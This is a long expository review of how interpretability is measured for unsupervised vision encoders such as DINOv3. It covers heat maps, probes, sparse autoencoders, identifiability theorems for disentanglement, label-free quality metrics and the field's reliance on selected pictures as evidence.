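# Measuring Interpretability in Unsupervised Representation Learning, and the Reliance on Visual Inspection

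## What does it mean to interpret a model trained without labels?

Interpretability is the study of how people can understand what a machine-learning model computes. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Researchers developed most interpretability methods for models trained with labels. For example, people tag each photograph "cat" or "dog" and the model learns to predict the tag, so anyone trying to explain a prediction already knows what the output means. Unsupervised learning means training a model on data without human labels, and the model's output is usually a long list of numbers that nobody has named. This makes it harder to explain the model and to tell whether an explanation is any good.

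### Encoders and representations

An encoder is the part of a model that turns an input into a vector of numbers, called the input's representation. Meta's image encoder DINOv3 is one example. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained the largest version, with 7 billion parameters, on unlabelled images. *vividRGB* (2026) uses a smaller version to pick out visual cues in photographs, and reports that it divides each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes 768 numbers for each patch. At the default input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a photograph has 196 patches and is represented by about 150,000 numbers.

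The encoder's numbers carry useful information. Engineers can freeze the encoder, meaning they leave its weights unchanged, and train a small classifier on its output for their own task. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports doing this with chest X-rays. The 7-billion-parameter encoder produced 4,096 numbers per image, and only a classifier with about 2.1 million parameters learned from X-ray labels. But nothing in the encoder's training determines what a given number, such as the 300th, stands for. Each of these numbers is called a latent unit.

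Self-supervised learning, the branch of unsupervised learning that produced DINOv3, creates its training task from the data itself instead of relying on labels. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Uelwer, Robine et al., 2023) reduces this to two steps, inventing a target for each image and then learning to predict that target with ordinary supervised methods.

In an autoencoder, the target is the image itself. The encoder compresses the image into a short vector, a second network (the decoder) rebuilds the image from that vector, and training reduces the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. Masked autoencoders hide a random set of patches and rebuild only those. A large share of the image must be hidden, for instance 75%, or the network can fill each gap from neighbouring pixels without learning much about the scene.

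Contrastive learning starts from copies of photographs that have been altered, for example by cropping, flipping or blurring. Training pulls together the representations of two copies of the same photograph (a positive pair) and pushes apart those of copies of different photographs (a negative pair). The standard version, SimCLR, comes from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). DINO-type encoders don't use negative pairs. As *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains, the network learns to predict, from one copy, the output that a slowly changing second network computes for another copy of the same photograph.

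Clustering-based methods create their own labels. In *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), the encoder computes a representation for every image, the k-means algorithm sorts the representations into groups, and the encoder then learns to predict each image's group number. The cycle repeats with the improved representations.

People still influence what a model learns when it is trained without labels. Lao (2026), in *Position*, points out that photographers centre the object they care about, that dataset builders choose which photographs to keep, and that contrastive training treats certain changes to a picture as unimportant because a researcher assumed they were. If a unit in DINOv3 seems to track "dog", this may be partly due to how people took and selected the pictures rather than to the training method.

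### Three jobs under one name

Researchers use the word "interpretability" for at least three jobs, and each needs its own measurement.

Some researchers want to explain why one input received the representation it did. They usually produce a heat map, which colours each part of the input by its estimated influence on the model. When a model is trained with labels, it is obvious what to explain. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a prostate cancer model with two outputs, the probability of death with treatment and without it. A doctor can ask what drove either one. DINOv3 has 768 outputs per patch, and none is an obvious choice to explain. For models like this, Crabbé and van der Schaar score each part of the input by its influence on the whole vector. Attention maps are a similar kind of picture. DINOv3 is a transformer,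 a network that combines the parts of its input in weighted sums, and an attention map shows the weights. To test either kind of picture, one would alter the highlighted pixels and check that the representation changes more than when one alters other pixels.

Other researchers want to know what a latent unit, or a cluster of representations, stands for. The answer should be a concept, a property that people can name or recognise, such as "striped" or "beach". Researchers usually collect the images on which a unit is most active and look for what they share, but it is easy to get the concept wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) searched DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, for a feature that tracks Brazil. They found one that was active on their pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet images that activated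 it most strongly showed lamps. A fair test of a description would check whether it predicts the unit's activity on new images, including near misses.

One can also start from a concept and train a probe, a simple predictor that reads the concept out of a representation. For example, a probe might be a linear formula over the 768 numbers that separates striped patches from plain ones. Training it requires labelled examples of the concept, and its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The information can also be present without any training. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* cites a result for AlexNet, an early image network, with random weights. A small classifier on top of it reached 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing gives 0.1%. A probe's score therefore means little without the same probe's score on an untrained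 network for comparison. This comparison is a sanity check, a test with a known answer, because replacing the learned weights with random ones should lower the score a lot.

The remaining approach is to train a representation whose units people can understand from the start. Crabbé and van der Schaar consider disentangled autoencoders the best example. These models push each unit toward tracking a single property of the data. Concept bottleneck models build a set of concepts into the architecture, and their original form requires retraining the model. The relevant measurements are whether people understand the specially trained units better than those of an ordinary model, and how much performance is lost. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise".

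Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the others. For example, an accurate heat map of one photograph does not show what unit 300 represents.

### Faithfulness and comprehensibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. A faithful explanation can still be impossible to follow. Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand and use an explanation or a latent unit.

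A printout of every multiplication and addition that DINOv3 carries out on one photograph would be a perfectly faithful record of the computation, but it would have billions of entries, too many for anyone to work through.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the opposite failure with an invented heat map over text. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The heat map would score well in a study that measured only how well people did with it.

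Jacovi and Goldberg use the term plausibility for how convincing an explanation is. Plausibility is narrower than comprehensibility, since an explanation can convince a person who then cannot do anything with it. They worry that a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend may mistake a persuasive explanation for the model's real reasoning. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. That seems right when people only give their opinion of an explanation. It is less clear when people use the explanation to predict what the model will do, a kind of task that Jacovi and Goldberg describe among the existing approaches to faithfulness.

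*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that there is no agreed metric for faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as "an open validation problem". Faithfulness is hard to test in large part because there is rarely a ground truth, a known correct answer to check the explanation against.

### Experts, lay people or nobody

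In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim observed that evaluation in the field relied largely on "you'll know it when you see it". As an alternative, they proposed sorting evaluations by who takes part and how close the task is to real use. Researchers still rely on visual inspection. For example, Siméoni and colleagues ask readers "do you agree with DINOv3?" under a figure of similarity maps and invite them to zoom in.

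Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing the real task. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the help of the explanations, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. The baseline should be how much explanations written by people help other people with the same task. These experiments give strong evidence but are expensive. DINOv3 is a general-purpose encoder with no single real task, so a good result with radiologists might not hold for people who map forests.

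Human-grounded evaluation tests lay people on a simplified version of the real task. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and an explanation, or work out how the input would have to change to change the output. Prediction suits classifiers, where the output is a word. An encoder might output 768 unnamed numbers, which nobody can predict, so the researcher has to ask about something smaller, such as whether a given unit will be active on the next image.

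Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a proxy metric, such as the number of nonzero weights or the depth of a decision tree, because researchers cannot measure the property they care about directly. This is inexpensive and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or metric in question, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. Without that validation, a better score does not show that people would understand the model better.

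### Sparse autoencoders

Reading a representation one neuron at a time often fails because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the vector space rather than its own axis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out this hypothesis in small networks.

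*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates the idea with three colours in two dimensions. The colours are three evenly spread arrows on a plane, so at least two of them have a component along each axis. The arrows interfere with one another a little, but the interference seldom matters if few features are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover the arrows. It takes a finished representation x and rewrites it as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set, the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

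z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many inputs

The input x might be the 768 numbers for one image patch. The code z is a much longer list, nearly all zeros, with one entry for each feature. It has 8,192 entries in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and 24,576 in the work of Stevens and colleagues. The matrix W_enc and the offset b_enc determine how active each feature is, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec holds the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of the active features' directions plus a constant, b_dec.

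The loss adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error, and λ sets the balance between them. The penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. Some versions use a σ that keeps only the k largest entries, and *SplInterp* (2025) points out that these need no penalty. Reconstruction can be very good; in the aircraft study it accounted for 99.8% of the variance on test images.

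The features are also latent units, but there is reason to expect them to be clearer than neurons. The architecture sets the axes of the original representation, and these need not match the directions the model learned to use in training. The dictionary has room for a separate entry for each direction, and the sparsity penalty favours a dictionary in which a few entries account for each input. If the superposition hypothesis holds, those entries should correspond to the model's own features. Early results fitted this expectation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) found that features scored higher than neurons on an automated test, though the advantage was minimal in the final layer.

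It is still only an expectation, since no term in the loss rewards a feature for being understandable. The assumption that each concept is a single direction may also be wrong. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), a study of DINO, proposes that concepts occupy regions of the space instead. If so, a dictionary of single directions is the wrong way to represent them. People can also make several different claims about a feature that looks clear. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help someone steer the sentiment of what a model writes, or play a part in the model's own decision about sentiment, and that evidence for one of these does not establish the others.

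## Why is there no reference answer to check an explanation against?

For most trained networks, including those trained with labels, nobody has a correct explanation to check others against. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, give the example of a network that predicts diabetes from a few medical measurements. They applied four explanation methods to one positive prediction, and the methods disagreed. SHAP, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the patient's data, counted the patient's body mass index as evidence against diabetes. Integrated Gradients, which uses how steeply the output changes with each input, counted it as evidence for diabetes. The dataset's label can't show which method is right, because it records whether the patient has diabetes and not why the network predicted it.

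Researchers have tried substitutes for the missing answer. If the model is a linear formula such as 0.7 × X₁ + 0.3 × X₂, they can treat the coefficients as the correct explanation. Rawal and colleagues point out that the usual agreement scores then compare only signs and rankings, so an explanation with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 scores the same as one with 0.99 and 0.01. With images, researchers often count a heat map as correct if it highlights the labelled object, whether or not the model used it. Researchers can also alter the highlighted inputs and see if the output changes, which needs no reference answer. Rawal and colleagues object that this tests the model on artificial inputs and relies on the same main assumption as many of the explanation methods it is supposed to judge.

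All of this applies to supervised models, but training without labels adds difficulties that a classifier either does not have or has only in its hidden layers.

### Choosing an output to explain

Most heat-map methods trace the causes of a single number. Crabbé and van der Schaar write the importance of input feature i as aᵢ(fⱼ, x), where x is the input and fⱼ is one component of the model's output. The user has to choose j first. For a classifier, j is usually the predicted class or the correct one. Users can also combine known outputs into new ones that make sense. For example, the difference between the two death probabilities in the prostate cancer model is the effect of treatment, but the difference between two of an encoder's 768 unnamed outputs has no known meaning. Crabbé and van der Schaar avoid choosing j by using an inner product to turn the whole output vector into one number.

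Another way out is to train a probe on the frozen encoder and explain the probe's output, for example its score for "bighorn sheep". Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, found that the heat maps then depend heavily on how one trains the probe. A standard linear probe has a weight vector w_c for each class c, and it turns a representation a into probabilities with the softmax formula:

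p_c = exp(w_c · a) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · a)

Adding the same vector v to every class's weights multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(v · a), so the factor cancels. The probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every image, but the heat map can change completely because the explanation method uses the weights.

Gairola and colleagues constructed two such equivalent probes and tested them on photographs of different classes arranged in a grid. The test score is the share of positive importance that falls on the photograph of the class being explained. One probe scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%, although they make identical predictions from the same encoder. Training the probe with binary cross-entropy, which penalises each class's score separately, removes the freedom to shift all the scores together. It also produced better-localised heat maps for both supervised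 and self-supervised encoders.

An ordinary classifier has the same freedom in its last layer, but that layer is part of the model people want to understand. In unsupervised representation learning, a researcher has added the layer, so the heat map partly reflects their choice of loss function.

### Training does not fix the axes

Instead of using heat maps, a researcher could ask what each latent unit stands for. This question would have a definite answer if training forced each unit to track one property of the world. A small example shows why training on unlabelled data does not force this.

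Imagine a dataset of pictures of a ball. The pictures vary only in the ball's horizontal position, z₁, and its brightness, z₂. The two are independent, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so u₁ and u₂ are again two independent Gaussians with variance 1. A decoder that receives u can rotate it back to z and draw the same picture as a decoder that receives z. The two models therefore produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, and no number of unlabelled pictures could be used to tell them apart.

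However, the second model's units are harder to interpret. If the ball moves right by a distance of 1 at constant brightness, only z₁ changes in the first model. In the second, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71. Since u₁ also rises when the ball gets brighter, it is hard to name.

One might hope that this is a peculiarity of Gaussians, which look the same from every direction. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it isn't. Their theorem concerns any model that generates data from two or more independent latent variables z with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

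- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. Formally, ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ is nonzero almost everywhere for all i and j.

An encoder that recovers z perfectly is completely entangled with respect to f(z). Both z and f(z) fit the data equally well, so a method that uses only the data cannot identify which one is right.

The proof reduces every case to the Gaussian one. A function g replaces each latent variable by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1. A function h converts each percentile into the value that a standard Gaussian has at that percentile. An orthogonal matrix A with no zero entries (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) then mixes all the variables without changing their joint distribution, as in the ball example. Finally, one undoes h and g:

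f(z) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(z))))

Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, so there are infinitely many functions f. For example, if two factors are uniform between 0 and 1 and A is the 45-degree rotation from above, the point (0.5, 0.5) stays where it is, but (0.5, 0.9) moves to about (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the second factor therefore raises both new variables from 0.5 to about 0.82.

The theorem is about models that generate data. Current encoders often have no decoder, but a similar problem arises for at least one of them. *LeJEPA* (2025) describes a self-supervised method that combines a prediction task with a penalty that pushes the representations toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in all directions. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, studied this method in an idealised world with independent Gaussian factors, where each factor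 has correlation ρ between two views of a scene. They proved that the best possible encoder outputs Qz, where z is the vector of factors and Q can be any orthogonal matrix. Curved functions of the factors do worse because a linear function keeps the correlation ρ between the two views, while a quadratic part keeps only ρ² and a cubic part only ρ³. Every choice of Q does equally well, so the encoder recovers the factors without distortion but leaves their axes unknown.

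For some purposes this does no harm. Klindt and colleagues also prove that a planner can work just as well in the rotated coordinates if its cost function does not depend on the choice of axes. It matters more when someone wants to read or change one unit. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that should slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If one unit mixes the positions of both objects, changing it to move the cup also moves the knife.

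Real encoders are less symmetrical than this theory assumes. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) found that the method's penalty does not achieve an equal spread in practice. An unequal spread makes some directions stand out, but there is no evident reason for them to match properties people have names for.

An explanation of a classifier's output can be checked against the label that gives that output a known meaning, but the units in the classifier's hidden layers have no labels.

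### What the theorem leaves open

Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement requires assumptions about both the model and the data, not that it is hopeless. They suggested exploring weak supervision and the order of events in time. Weak supervision means partial information, such as which pictures belong together. In the ball example, pairs of pictures known to differ only in brightness would be enough, because within each pair z₁ stays constant while u₁ and u₂ both change.

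Since then, researchers have found assumptions that need no labels. Zheng and colleagues assume that no two factors affect exactly the same set of pixels. Suppose that one factor affects 40 pixels and another affects 60 different ones. After a 45-degree rotation, each unit affects all 100, so the total number of dependencies rises from 100 to 200. Searching for the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers the original factors, up to their order and sign, even when they are Gaussian. This also requires that the effects of different factors never cancel exactly. Some natural factors break the main assumption. For example, a photograph's overall brightness and contrast both affect practically every pixel.

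*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) assumes instead that each factor changes the image in a direction at right angles to the changes made by the others. The paper presents its result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. It seems more accurate to call it an example of what Locatello and colleagues asked for, since the result depends on the new assumption. When the factors are independent, the paper's proof also requires that at most one be Gaussian, so it would not resolve the ball example.

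Simon and colleagues also discuss a ball on a field, whose position can be described by x and y or by distance and angle. In both systems, changing one coordinate moves the ball at right angles to the direction it moves when the other changes, so that condition alone isn't enough to choose between them. If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere on the field, assuming that the coordinates are independent favours x and y. When independence isn't assumed, Simon and colleagues prefer coordinates in which every combination of values can occur, which again favours x and y. A football coach might still find distance and angle from the goal easier to use. Even a proof that training recovers a unique set of axes does not show that people will understand them.

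*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) gives further conditions of this kind, which guarantee that groups of latent variables can be recovered. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that only a few features are active in each input. All of these assumptions are hard to check for a real collection of photographs, because that would require knowing the true factors.

### Groupings that no dataset labels

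Researchers can also compare what a model has learned with labels that people made for another purpose. For example, they might cluster the representations of ImageNet photographs and check whether each cluster matches an ImageNet category. A good match is evidence that people can name the cluster, but a poor match is hard to interpret, because the cluster may contain unrelated photographs or photographs that share a property nobody labelled.

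Some poor matches are clearly of the second kind. *Self-Supervised Classification Network* (2021) shows clusters from its own model that score badly because they combine several kinds of bird, or televisions and computer screens, which ImageNet lists separately. Conversely, *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (2022) includes two clusters that both match the label "French horn". The researchers could explain the difference between them only after adding labels for other properties. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi found in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (2020) that people could learn to recognise many clusters that matched ImageNet poorly.

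Adding more labels helps, but no list of labels is complete. A score based on labels therefore depends on both the model and the list, and can rise when someone extends the list without changing the model. This problem mostly affects unsupervised models and hidden layers, since a classifier's output categories are the labels themselves.

### Accuracy is a different property

A probe can easily measure how well a representation serves later tasks, but its accuracy doesn't show how understandable the representation is. In the ball example, z and u have the same probe accuracy, because a linear probe on the rotated units can rotate its weights in the same way and give exactly the same answers.

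Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show another gap between accuracy and understanding. They gave DINOv3 cartoon scenes in which they knew the positions of four people and two animals. Linear probes recovered the 12 position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers predicted the encoder's 768 numbers from the positions, they could account for only 18% of the variance, compared with 2% for an untrained encoder. Linear probes can therefore recover the positions accurately even when the positions don't linearly explain most of the variation in the representation. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model they tested, probe R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance that the positions explained fell from 26% to 17%. This share depends on which factors researchers test,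 and it misses factors that the encoder represents along a curve.

Other researchers have tried to measure the quality of representations, meaning their accuracy on later tasks, from their geometry alone, without labels or a probe. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) tested seven of these metrics on 260 vision models. For each of six image datasets, they ranked the models by each metric and by the accuracy of a linear classifier, then calculated the correlation between the rankings.

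Intrinsic dimension did best overall. It estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe the representations, which may be far fewer than 768 if the representations lie on a curved surface. For each image i, the ratio μᵢ is the distance from its representation to the second-nearest one divided by the distance to the nearest. In a space with many dimensions, the two distances tend to be similar, so μᵢ is close to 1. For N images, the estimate is N / Σ log μᵢ. A lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, but the correlation ranged from −0.76 for flower species to −0.18 for types of scene.

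The results changed when the researchers separated the models by training method. For four of the metrics, the table shows on how many of the six datasets each had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy.

| Metric | What it measures | 32 self-supervised models | 209 supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | Coordinates needed to describe the representations | 5 | 3 |
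| Self-Cluster | Clumping, from 0 (evenly spread over a sphere) to 1 (all at one point) | 5 | 0 |
| NE-Sum | Total variance divided by the variance in the largest direction | 6 | 3 |
| RankMe | Effective number of directions in use | 2 | 5 |

Among self-supervised models, Self-Cluster's correlation with accuracy was between −0.63 and −0.91 on the five datasets where it worked, so models with less clumping were more accurate. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute this to training methods that deliberately spread representations out to keep them from collapsing to a single point. Supervised training doesn't aim to do this. The sample of self-supervised models is small, and the result also depends on the type of network. Among vision transformers, the family that includes DINOv3, Self-Cluster had no significant correlation with accuracy on any dataset. A metric chosen because it worked on one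 group of models could easily be misleading on another.

Even a metric that predicted accuracy perfectly would not show whether people can understand a model's units. Arputharaj and colleagues did not test comprehensibility. All four metrics in the table depend only on distances, angles and variances along the representation's main directions, which stay the same when the representation is rotated. An encoder in which every unit tracked one nameable property would therefore get the same scores as a rotated copy in which every unit mixed all of those properties.

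## What do researchers show in place of a measurement, and how far can looking be trusted?

When researchers have no reference answer, they often show readers a picture and let them judge it. Stuhr (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Representation Learning*, names probes as the most common way to evaluate a representation and lists examining it "empirically or visually" among the alternatives. Eastwood and Williams wrote in 2018 that visual inspection was the standard method for disentangled representations. A picture's strength as evidence depends first on how its author made it.

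### How the pictures are made

Heat-map methods differ in how they estimate each pixel's influence on the number they explain. The simplest use the gradient, which is how fast that number changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the number itself and divides it among the units one layer below, in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this down to the pixels. If unit k has relevance R_k and unit j below it contributed z_jk, then j receives

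R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) R_k

where i runs over all the units in j's layer. Authors usually infer that the model relied on the brightest parts of the map.

Attention maps come directly from the model's own attention weights. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard example, DINO. DINO turns each patch of an image into a vector called a token and adds a class token, which gathers information from the whole image and, despite its name, has no connection to any label. In each attention layer, every token has a query vector q and a key vector k. The affinity between the class token and patch i is the dot product q_class · k_i (*Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era*, 2024). A softmax turns the affinities into positive weights that sum to 1, and colouring each patch by its weight gives the map. Each layer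 computes several sets of weights in parallel, in components called heads. The small version of DINO has 6 heads per layer.

Caron and colleagues drew maps from the last layer. With 8-pixel patches and 480-pixel images, each map had 3,600 patches, enough to pick out a small flag. They concluded that "the model automatically learns class-specific features leading to unsupervised object segmentations".

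They also measured how well the attention matched objects. They kept the patches that held 60% of the attention and compared the resulting mask with object outlines from a labelled dataset. The score was the area shared by the mask and the outline, divided by the total area the two covered. The small DINO model with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9, the same architecture trained with labels scored 27.3, and a random baseline scored 22.0.

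This is good evidence that DINO's attention overlaps with objects, but weaker evidence about what the representation depends on. The attention weight on a patch multiplies the patch's value vector, so a large weight adds little to the output if that vector is short. By the last layer, each token also contains information from other patches, so the weight on a position does not measure how much the pixels there contribute.

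Another result from Caron and colleagues suggests that a model's attention maps can differ a lot from its representations. With 8-pixel patches, the supervised model's attention masks scored 23.7, barely above the random baseline of 21.8, while DINO's scored 44.7. But when the researchers used the patch representations to follow objects through a video, the supervised model scored 66.0 and DINO 69.9. Although the two scales aren't comparable, someone looking only at the attention maps would have expected a much larger gap in the video test.

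The choice of layer and token also affects the score. *Teaching Matters* (2022) applied the same 60% rule at every layer of several transformers. In late layers, the maps of a supervised model and of CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, were much worse than those of self-supervised models. The difference was smaller in early and middle layers. Averaging the attention of the patch tokens instead of using the class token greatly raised CLIP's final-layer score.

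Researchers run a dataset through the model, rank the images by a latent unit's activity and print the top few, say nine. If all nine show stripes, they call the unit a "stripe" unit. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so nine are fewer than one in 100,000, and they don't show how the unit responds to images that activate it less.

Synthetic feature visualisation doesn't use photographs. The researcher starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make the unit more active:

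x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x

Here a(x) is the unit's activity on image x and η is a small step size. Extra penalties keep the image from turning into noise that only a network responds to. The method is appealing because the resulting image should contain only what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph of a striped shirt also shows the collar, and the unit might be responding to that.

In a latent traversal, the researcher encodes an image, changes one unit in small steps while holding the others fixed, and uses a decoder to turn each version into a picture. In the ball example, changing z₁ would produce a row of pictures in which the ball slides sideways at constant brightness, whereas changing u₁ would make it slide and brighten together. If only one property changes across the row, authors infer that the unit tracks that property. But each row starts from a single image, and the same unit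 may behave differently when the starting image is different.

Two-dimensional plots show many representations at once. t-SNE converts the distances between representations into probabilities p_ij that i and j are neighbours, does the same for points on a plane to get q_ij, and moves the points to minimise

Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij)

The t-SNE method applies a large penalty when true neighbours end up far apart and a small one when unrelated points end up close together. Local neighbourhoods are therefore fairly reliable, but the distance between two clusters may mean nothing. UMAP, a similar method, builds a graph of nearest neighbours and lays it out on a plane. Researchers usually colour the points by a known label and take separate patches of colour as a sign that the model has learned the categories. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) showed that, with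 unsuitable settings, t-SNE produces clusters from random noise.

### How often pictures are the only evidence

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. They found the papers by searching titles from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret". A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look reasonable, though this share fell over the period. About 58% used a quantitative test and 22% ran a study with people. About a quarter of the studies with people, or around 5% of all 312 papers, involved experts in the relevant field.

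Among the 58% of papers with a quantitative test, 73 measured only one property, often what Nauta and colleagues call coherence, or agreement with what people already believe. Coherence tests measure plausibility, so the 58% includes papers that never tested faithfulness.

For a later count, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. By this count, 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. When the researchers answered 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time. None of the questions covered whether a paper relied only on examples, so the count can't show whether the 33% has fallen further.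 The researchers also surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, and 23.5% said they had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower figure for studies with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a publication database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract, and 128 of these (0.7% of the total) included a human study. The search would miss a study whose abstract described its participants in other words, so 0.7% is better read as a lower bound. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. The other two counts are both higher than 7%, though they cover only selective conferences.

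All of these figures concern papers about explanation. The title of Caron and colleagues' paper contains none of Nauta and colleagues' search terms, so their review would have missed it, along with most of the literature on unsupervised representation learning.

The practice is still current there. Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026), in *ViTAMINS*, trained vision transformers with contrastive learning and added artificial negative examples that are hard to tell from the positives. They list "sharper attention maps with better object boundary alignment" as one of five improvements. In the main text, they support this with pictures, pointing out details such as a bear's head and claws, but give no score for the maps. They did score the patch representations on video segmentation, where the small model reached 44.3. A comparable contrastive method without the artificial negatives reached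 42.2, and the original DINO, whose training was longer and more elaborate, reached 61.8. The improvement looks larger in the pictures than the 2.1 points measured in the video test.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues also present their maps as evidence that object outlines can emerge outside DINO's family of methods, though researchers had supposedly thought they could not. Caron and colleagues had already written in 2021 that the property seemed to be common to self-supervised methods. *Teaching Matters* had then measured it and found scores comparable to DINO's for a contrastive method and for two methods that predict hidden patches.

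### Selected examples

Authors rarely have room for every picture, so they choose which to show. Caron and colleagues' comparison of DINO with the supervised model shows "the best head for both models". If "best" means closest to the labelled outlines, the choice used labels, and a user without labels would not know which head to look at. *Efficient Self-supervised Vision Transformers for Representation Learning* (2021) shows all 6 heads of DINO next to 6 of the 24 heads of its own model, EsViT, ranked by how widely their attention spreads. The rest are in an appendix. The caption includes this information, but a reader comparing the two rows still sees all of DINO's heads and only a quarter of EsViT's.

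Examples selected by a fixed rule can still mislead, because they depend on which dataset was chosen. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual units in a self-supervised language model. They found the sentences that activated each unit most in each of several collections of text, and asked people to describe what those sentences had in common. The sentences from one collection often shared a clear pattern, but the same unit could show a different pattern in another collection. The same happened with directions that combined several units.

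Part of their explanation is geometric. Each collection occupies only a small region of the model's representation space, so the sentences farthest along any direction within that region are likely to lie close together and therefore resemble one another, even if the direction has no simple meaning across the whole space. The "Brazil" feature whose most activating ImageNet pictures showed lamps may be a similar case. A researcher can guard against this with little extra work by repeating the search on a second, very different dataset.

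### Weak links between picture and model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what the model has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they drew the heat maps again and compared them with the originals, by eye and with similarity scores. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a map that explains why the trained network recognised a bird should change when the weights are replaced.

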